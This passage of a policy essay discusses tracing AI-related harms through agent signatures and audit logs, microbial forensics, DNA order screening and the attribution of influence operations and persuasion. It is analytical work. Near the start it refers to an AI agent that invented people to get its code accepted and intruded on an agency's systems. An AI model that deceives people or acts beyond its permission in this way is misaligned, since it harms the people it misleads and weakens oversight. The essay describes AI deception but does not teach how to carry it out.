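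A plain label would be easy to forge, so the operator can sign each request with a secret cryptographic key. The website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. OpenAI introduced such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. The signature should come from the operator's systems, outside the agent's control, because an agent that invents people to get its code accepted might also try to avoid identifying itself.

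If the agent in the Medicare case had signed its requests, Services Australia could have contacted OpenAI in June. But the agency would first have had to notice the intrusion, and an identifier does not help detect intrusions.

Chan and colleagues also proposed activity logs. A useful log would record the user's instructions, the model version, each action the agent took, the response it received and the time. To reveal tampering, the operator adds to each entry a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can later detect changes without having seen the log's contents.

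This method can show that nobody has changed an entry since the operator sent the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the operator recorded everything. Even an honest and complete log may not fully establish what happened. AISI had its agents' transcripts but still could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. For a rule about unintended actions, however, the human instructions matter more than the agent's understanding, and a log records those instructions well.

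The deployer usually holds the log, which creates a conflict of interest when the deployer is also the likely defendant. Storing a full copy elsewhere would make evidence harder to destroy, but it would also make users' private instructions more likely to leak. Someone also has to read the logs. OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct the June intrusion, but its security team may have taken nearly eight weeks to find it.

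People who want to cause harm have little reason to register their agents. A website could refuse requests from agents without identifiers, but it may not be able to tell such an agent from a person using a browser. Demanding identification from every visitor would end anonymous browsing. Criminals could also steal a registered operator's key and send investigators to the wrong company. Chan and colleagues suggest that computing providers and other services that agents depend on could help by requiring identification for access. This might work against someone who rents servers, but not someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a website would have good reason to block an agent without one, though it still would not know who was running it.

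## Biological attacks: what microbial forensics can and cannot show

Because disease also occurs naturally, investigators of a suspected biological attack first have to work out whether there was an attack. If there was, they ask whether someone engineered the organism, which laboratory it came from, and who released it. Microbial forensics, the analysis of microbes as evidence, can often show whether someone altered an organism's genes and sometimes points to a laboratory, but it rarely identifies a person.

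Answering one forensic question may not help much with the next. For example, finding that an organism was not engineered does not show that the outbreak was natural, because an unaltered organism can escape from a laboratory or be used as a weapon.

### Natural, accidental or deliberate

In The Dalles, Oregon, 751 people fell ill after eating at restaurants in the autumn of 1984. Health officials suspected poor hygiene among the staff, but the medical evidence was also consistent with deliberate contamination. A year later, the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of its members of contaminating salad bars, and a police investigation confirmed his accusation.

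Governments can also disguise an accident as a natural outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), cites the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists took well over a decade to establish that the bacteria had leaked from a military plant.

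The origin of COVID-19 remains contested after more than six years. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that investigators tracing an outbreak need early samples, a clear picture of its spread, and reference material for comparison. A World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025 that China had not supplied the genetic sequences from early patients that the group had requested, or details of the work done in Wuhan's laboratories. The group thought the available evidence favoured a natural spread from animals but could not rule out a laboratory accident. American intelligence agencies are also divided. The FBI favours a laboratory origin, while several other agencies favour an animal origin. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

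By 2023, all of those agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all agreed that nobody had genetically engineered it. These conclusions don't settle the dispute over its origin, because a laboratory can also leak a virus it collected from an animal. As long as the origin is unknown, the chance that someone answers for the harm (q) is zero, even if someone was at fault.

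Some of the obstacles are political, and better science would not remove them. Since 1987 the United Nations has had a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, but no one has ever invoked it for a biological one. Within a country, police want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors want to share them quickly. Investigators also need routine disease monitoring, because without it they cannot tell an unusual outbreak from a gap in the data. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including grants for disease monitoring, but a court ordered it to restore some of those grants in the states that had sued.

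### The 2001 anthrax letters

Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) records that 22 people developed anthrax and five died. Investigators knew the attack was deliberate once they had found the letters.

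Genetic comparison also established that the bacteria had not been engineered and that they belonged to a strain a US Army laboratory had shared with other laboratories around the world.

Finding the laboratory took much longer, because samples of the same strain are almost identical. Some of the bacteria from the letters formed unusual-looking colonies, and scientists found mutations associated with the differences. The FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories in several countries and tested them for four of these mutations. Eight of roughly 1,000 samples had all four, and the Justice Department connected all eight to a single flask at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

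More than 100 people had access to that flask or to material from it. If each had been equally likely to be the culprit, the chance that any one of them did it would have been below 1%, even with a perfect genetic match.

Identifying a suspect still required police work. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the case, interviewed over 10,000 witnesses and obtained 5,750 grand jury subpoenas. Building-access records showed that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had spent unusually long evenings in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. Printing flaws on the envelopes narrowed down the post offices that could have sold them. Investigators also read Ivins's emails and questioned him about a sample he had submitted.

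This evidence was circumstantial, and no jury heard it because Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone. Investigators had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, and the government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

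The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the scientific methods used in its investigation. The Council found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's bacteria, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The FBI's instructions for preparing samples were also imprecise, so laboratories may have prepared them differently, which weakened the comparisons. At most, the flask held an ancestor of the material in the letters, because someone must have grown that material separately. The Council could not estimate how much skill or time the attacker needed, so the powder itself did little to narrow the list of suspects.

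The review panel had no mandate to assess the police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt. Headlines made its review sound like a verdict on Ivins, but the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) was more careful, and the Associated Press (2011) noted that the panel had not contradicted the FBI's conclusion. The panel's findings make the case against Ivins depend more heavily on the access records and other circumstantial evidence than the Justice Department had suggested. Modern sequencing could probably link the mailed anthrax to the flask more firmly, but it could not identify which of the people who had used the flask was responsible.

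### Predicting a laboratory from its designs

The anthrax investigators relied on mutations that had arisen by chance. An engineered organism can offer another kind of evidence, because its designer had to choose which genetic parts to use and how to combine them. Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, call these choices together a "methodological signature", shaped by the designer's training, habits and resources.

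Genetic engineering attribution uses a classifier to recognise such signatures. Researchers train it on DNA sequences whose laboratory of origin they know. Given a new sequence, the classifier ranks every laboratory on its list by the probability that the sequence came from there. Top-1 accuracy is how often the right laboratory ranks first, and top-10 accuracy is how often it ranks among the first ten.

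Most of this research uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists engineer and share through a repository called Addgene. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. They found that a designer often leaves no single telltale sign, but a combination of common choices can be distinctive. Ethan Alley and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, used a larger Addgene collection and also predicted the country of origin.

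That larger collection became the basis of a public competition in 2020, described in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022). The competition covered 81,833 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories, and 299 teams submitted predictions.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt, 2018 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues, 2020 | 70% | 85% |
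| PlasmidHawk, 2021 | 76% | 85% |
| Winner of the public challenge | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) present a tool that compares sequences directly and shows which stretches of DNA produced the match. An expert witness could explain that to a court more easily than a neural network's output. The method in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) included the correct laboratory among its top ten predictions 90% of the time. It also beat an earlier neural network while training on a tenth of the data, which matters because many laboratories have published few sequences.

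These scores are impressive with over a thousand candidates, but an investigator might need a different measure. The combined prizewinners needed a list of 177 candidates to be 99% sure of including the right laboratory. Such a list could still be useful early in an investigation, since it would rule out most of the candidates. The prizewinners' probabilities were less reliable than their rankings, and the competition had rewarded only the rankings. A well-calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but three of the four prizewinners were badly calibrated.

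A more basic limitation is that a classifier can identify only laboratories on its list. The classifiers for AI-written code have the same flaw, but it matters more here. The competition's organisers pooled every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, "Unknown Engineered", which contained nearly two-thirds of the laboratories but only 7.5% of the sequences. At best, a classifier could assign a plasmid from one of these laboratories to that category, without identifying which laboratory made it.

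Classifiers do even worse on laboratories missing from the collection, which include many that investigators would most want to check. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public repositories. If the laboratory responsible had a 20% chance of being in the data, a classifier with the winner's accuracy would identify it about 16% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, it would likely point investigators to the wrong laboratory.

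A national reference library could fill some of these gaps. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that it would need ten to a hundred times as much data as current collections, with strict controls on access. FELIX, a US intelligence research programme, has shown that it can match engineered material to laboratories, but the government has not turned it into a working service. Even a complete library would not cover an amateur with no earlier designs or help with an unaltered natural organism, which has no designer. Crook and colleagues warn of a "gulf" between their tidy collection of plasmids and the cases investigators would face.

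### Sequences designed with AI

AI may both strengthen and weaken this evidence. PlasmidGPT, a generative model described in *Science Advances* in 2026, was trained on more than 153,000 engineered plasmids. It can recognise patterns typical of particular laboratories, and it can also design new sequences. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI could remove the traces that identify a designer, or whether fully AI-generated agents could be attributed.

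A designer who accepts a model's suggestions makes fewer personal choices, even when not trying to disguise the work. If many laboratories use the same model, their designs may resemble one another, and the signature will be better evidence of which software was used than of who used it. Investigators met a similar problem with ARTEX, the hacking tool that both state-linked groups and lone criminals adopted.

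Developers could deliberately add a signature to the sequences their models generate. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of watermarks in AI-generated proteins. DeepMind designed the watermark to leave a protein's function intact. Such a watermark could link a sequence to a model, but only if the attacker had used a model that adds one.

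### Customer checks and order records

Companies that make DNA to order can provide evidence that does not depend on recognising anyone's style. Those that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. If the company keeps a record of the order, investigators who later find a matching sequence can look up who ordered it, even if that customer's laboratory is not in any reference library.

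Screening can also prevent an attack, which makes DNA suppliers gatekeepers, like banks in fraud cases. But suppliers can only record what they sell. The anthrax attacker did not need synthetic DNA, and the useful records in that case showed who held samples and who had entered a building.

American suppliers began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount. Federal guidance later recommended that suppliers verify recipients of sequences of concern and keep records of transfers (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises it). On 5 November 2026 the White House went further with a policy that carries penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

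- Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
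- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The eight-year minimum for keeping order records leaves little margin for a slow investigation. The anthrax investigation took almost seven years to reach its final suspect. If tracing the origin of COVID-19 depended on order records, suppliers following this rule could soon start deleting them.

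A bigger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can keep selling without checks, and may undercut competitors that pay for them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives several experts' views. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but hopes suppliers will extend screening to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST's funding is secure.

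Congress could close the domestic gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every gene synthesis company that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an interest in this solution because most of the cost would fall on DNA manufacturers, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the letter too.

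Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that Britain planned tighter controls on AI in gene synthesis. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules on DNA suppliers as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell in the United States.

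Screening coverage is still far from complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, with enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers don't. The secrecy would help deter attacks, but investigators may find no records at the suppliers that remain outside the system.

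### What the threat of attribution can deter

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that reliable attribution would prevent attacks, because potential attackers would expect exposure and punishment. The argument is strongest for governments, because they have trade, territory and armed forces to lose, and other states can retaliate without proving their case in court. But the threat has to be credible, and the paper's inventory of American capabilities suggests it may not be. Of the five it considers most critical, two do not exist, one is in early research, one exists only in fragments and one is "rapidly degrading".

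Better attribution might also deter attackers who want to escape punishment. The anthrax attacker tried to stay anonymous, and so presumably cared about being caught. But even a q of 1 would not deter an attacker who expects to die or who wants the public to know who did it.

Penalties also stop increasing once the harm is large enough. Someone who murders five people already faces the heaviest sentence a court can impose, so the law cannot threaten a heavier one for killing five million. A laboratory that accidentally started a pandemic could not pay the damages, but it would still have a licence and a reputation to protect. The prospect of exposure might therefore make it more careful, though probably not as careful as the danger warranted.

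Attribution has uses besides punishment. It can prevent retaliation against the wrong country, and after an accident it shows other laboratories what to fix. It could also stop a second attack, if it were quick enough to come between attacks. The anthrax letters went out in two batches about three weeks apart, but the FBI took years to trace them.

Even with perfect forensics, prevention would still matter, as it does for other catastrophic harms. But prevention will sometimes fail. Deterrence by denial aims to make attacks harder or less effective, and DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) consider it insufficient by itself in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*.

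### How much AI helps a novice

The case for restricting models' biological abilities depends on how much those abilities help someone who could not otherwise mount an attack. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for skills with both legitimate and harmful uses. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, while the rest could use only the internet.

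Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

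The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain these themselves.

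The trial's biggest limitation now is its age. It ended in August 2025, and participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, because specialised biology tools were already reducing the kinds of errors that had held participants back, and people were getting better at using AI. A lack of manual skill may still slow beginners down, but a result from mid-2025 cannot show by how much in December 2026.

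If newer models do help novices more, they will also make forensics harder, because a novice has no earlier designs for a classifier to recognise and does not appear in the access records of any high-security laboratory. But novices who rely on AI also leave evidence in their prompts. The trial's participants sent their models an average of 23 prompts a day. If a developer had kept such prompts from a real attacker, investigators would have a record of the work as it happened.

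## Disinformation: identifying the operator and proving the harm

Saved prompts have already helped investigators uncover influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. An AI company can see what an operator asked its model to write, and a social media platform can see which accounts posted it. This evidence identifies a country or a contractor more often than a person. Naming the person may achieve little if they live abroad or have broken no law. It is also usually impossible to tell whose minds the operation changed.

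### How investigators link accounts

One fake account can look much like a real one, so investigators look for things that supposedly unrelated accounts share, such as infrastructure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader. All six were registered within two days. Facebook displayed the managers' locations for four of them, and these were Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

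Timing can also connect accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) links two groups of accounts on X partly because members of both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. All of these accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

Reused text is especially useful to an AI company because the company has the original. A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, asked for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different name. To anyone without the prompt, the tweets would have looked like the work of six people with similar opinions.

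Payments are harder to explain away. In 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published political videos.

Leaked documents can reveal who ordered a disinformation campaign and why. In 2024 journalists obtained internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that had imitated Western newspapers' websites. Operators also leak documents by accident. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", including one against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The report on that operation listed a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on several platforms. The most popular of the matching YouTube videos had four views. Such reports are better evidence of what staff tried than of what they achieved,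 since staff have reason to impress their managers.

All this evidence is weaker when a government acts through other groups. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) summarises Google's finding that Russian propaganda outlets, intelligence services, hacktivists and proxies are not clearly separated, which lets the government deny involvement.

### The International Burke Institute

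OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel.

| What OpenAI observed | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|
| Users wrote prompts in Russian, hid their locations with VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. | The accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. |
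| Their text appeared on five platforms, sometimes under the institute's name and sometimes under the names of apparently ordinary people. | The apparently ordinary people were probably fake. |
| Of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies, some with the wrong author. | The operators wanted the site to look legitimate while hiding where its articles came from. |
| An article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light. | Somebody had probably machine-translated it from a Slavic language. |
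| One user designed logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of them in Russian. | The channels were part of the same operation. |

The copying is the easiest part to verify, because anyone can compare the articles with the originals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed real experts without their consent, including some of the Council's own. Outsiders cannot check the evidence about the users' location in the same way, because only OpenAI has the account records.

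Even if every inference in the table is right, the operator is still unknown. OpenAI named no person, company or government agency. It also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia. They might have participated knowingly or been fooled by the operators.

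OpenAI banned the accounts. This stopped some of the promotion but did not remove the website, whose articles had not come from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI sometimes has a stake in the cases it investigates. Its June report concerned Chinese campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself. The company thought one group of users probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial government clients, but it could not establish which institution the other group belonged to. That caution makes the report more credible, though readers still see only the cases OpenAI chooses to publish.

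### The robocall that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

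Each telephone company that carries a call records which company handed it the call, so investigators can work backwards from the voter's phone. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, did this with the carriers' help and reached Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network. Lingo told Fortune (2024) that it had helped the authorities identify who was behind the calls. The tracing also led to Life Corporation, which was involved in sending them.

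The public learned who had commissioned the recording about a month after the calls, when Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make it. Kramer admitted organising the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reports that Kramer was then working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Phillips denied any knowledge of the scheme.

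The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, so it could have fined someone who hired a human impersonator in the same way. It also sought $2 million from Lingo for failing to follow rules that require carriers to check whether callers are entitled to the numbers they display. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo settled for $1 million, and CyberScoop adds that the company had to start following those rules.

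New Hampshire prosecutors were less successful. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. The charges included 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum sentence of seven years. Kramer has called the recording a publicity stunt and argued in court that it did no harm because Biden was not on the ballot. It is unclear whether the jury accepted that argument, because juries do not give reasons for their verdicts.

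Later that year, in a civil case supported by the League of Women Voters, a federal court ruled against Kramer and barred him from sending more deceptive AI-generated robocalls. Three companies, including Lingo, had already settled. Kramer has said he will not pay the FCC's fine, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. The FCC cannot collect it unless the Justice Department sues him.

Few attribution cases will be easier than Kramer's, which had telephone records, a witness and a confession. He faced arrest, a trial and a court order, but avoided prison. The company that agreed to pay was the carrier, which acted as a gatekeeper and had a business to protect.

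### Known operators in Russia

Better evidence might still expose the people behind the Burke Institute. It would make less difference against Storm-1516, a Russian network that has spread fabricated stories in the West since 2023.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The video was probably AI-generated, and independent researchers connected it to the Storm-1516 network, which had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

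VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, has analysed 77 of this network's operations. According to Odessa Journal, the agency says a man believed to be an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, oversees the network's coordination and finances. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that a Bloomberg investigation, based partly on Ukrainian intelligence, found that a GRU unit had paid for the network's servers and AI tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in blaming the GRU, but the French account points to the same unit.

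One alleged contributor is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025, and Russia gave him a medal the same month. Sanctions can freeze assets in Europe and restrict travel, but are a weak threat to someone whose host government rewards the work. As with the leaders of ransomware gangs, the first three steps of attribution may succeed while the fourth fails.

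Public attribution still has some value, because voters can discount a video once they know where it came from, and platforms can look for related accounts. But both responses have to be quick. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating its accusation to users.

### When the falsehood is lawful

An American who spreads political falsehoods may be easy to identify but have done nothing punishable. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech. Governments can punish established categories such as fraud and defamation, but a law that singles out other speech for its content must usually pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

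Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law in January 2026, in a suit by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. The law prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive, digitally made election advertisements without a prominent disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Park reasoned that fraud and defamation typically require actual harm, whereas Hawaii's law required only a "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. The state also had alternatives, including rebutting false claims, teaching voters to recognise deepfakes and enforcing existing laws.

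In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against a former state legislator and his political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements containing AI-generated material. In 2025 a court had already struck down a California law that allowed lawsuits over election deepfakes (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*).

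The courts have not rejected every such law. In February 2026, an appeals court left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in place during a lawsuit, but only because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for its suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

In August, the same court, the Eighth Circuit, made a broader ruling in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026) on a different Minnesota law, which bans knowingly false statements intended to stop people from voting. The court ordered a temporary block on enforcing the law against a group that says some people with felony convictions cannot vote. The judges explained that fraud is punishable because somebody relies on the lie and is harmed by it, but Minnesota's law did not require anyone to have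 relied on the false statement.

That reasoning would make a robocall law harder to defend if it punished false content without proof that voters acted on it. But the Minnesota group was openly defending a disputed reading of the state constitution, while Kramer's call attributed invented words to the president. The Supreme Court also wrote in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to faked voices and false voting instructions would therefore have a better chance in court than Hawaii's.

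These limits mostly protect people in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the First Amendment does not shield Storm-1516, although the Americans who repost its videos do have those rights.

### How persuasive AI is, in experiments and in use

Proof that a campaign changed minds would matter in court but is hard to obtain. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again.

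AI shifted opinions more than every group of people it was tested against, by 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to prepare. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

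Much of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

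Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built, and after four weeks randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

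The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments shifted it by an estimated 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason was that only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot for everyone, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. But even those who encountered the arguments changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, apparently because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

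The covert chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, so a company that used more aggressive ones might have more effect. Even so, participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The two papers are fairly consistent with each other, since AI can be very persuasive when someone argues with it, but people seldom do. Neither paper measured the effect of a fake video like the one about Talarico, or of comments from invented people.

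### From an average effect to a victim

Suppose that 30% of people would support a policy without talking to a chatbot, and 51% would support it after talking to one. The average effect is 21 points. That could mean that 21 in every 100 people moved towards the policy and nobody moved away, or that 30 moved towards it and 9 moved away. The average does not identify the people who changed their minds, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought without the conversation.

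A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Even if nobody moved away from the policy, only 21 of the 51 supporters, or 41%, would owe their view to the chatbot. Any one of them picked at random would probably have supported it regardless. If the effect were 1 point, the share would be 1 in 31, or about 3%. (The 30% starting figure is invented, but the two effects are the sizes that Velez and colleagues found.)

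Experimenters can measure persuasion somewhat better because they ask for people's opinions beforehand. A participant who opposed a policy and supported it 15 minutes later was quite possibly persuaded. A real campaign has no such record and no comparison group. The people who see its posts may already agree with them, and view counts do not show how many viewers could vote in the race, let alone how they voted.

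The person in a fake video is much easier to identify as a victim. Talarico could try to sue for defamation without proving that the video changed anyone's vote, but would need a defendant within a court's reach.

Some laws avoid the need to prove harm by punishing the attempt. The League of Women Voters' suit relied partly on the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits attempting to intimidate voters as well as intimidating them. The FCC likewise did not have to find anyone who stayed home because of Kramer's call.

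### Controls on models or on distribution

In Shavell's model, difficulty in tracing a harm to its cause is a reason to prefer rules set in advance over liability afterwards. The harms of influence operations are hard to trace, but in the United States the First Amendment restricts many of the rules legislators might set.

The cases give little support to restricting what models can do. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The same user's reports described the operators running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. Limits on persuasive ability would also affect charities and lawful political campaigns. Capping the length and speed of a chatbot's replies removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters, and a developer could impose such a cap, but anyone running their own copy of a model could lift it.

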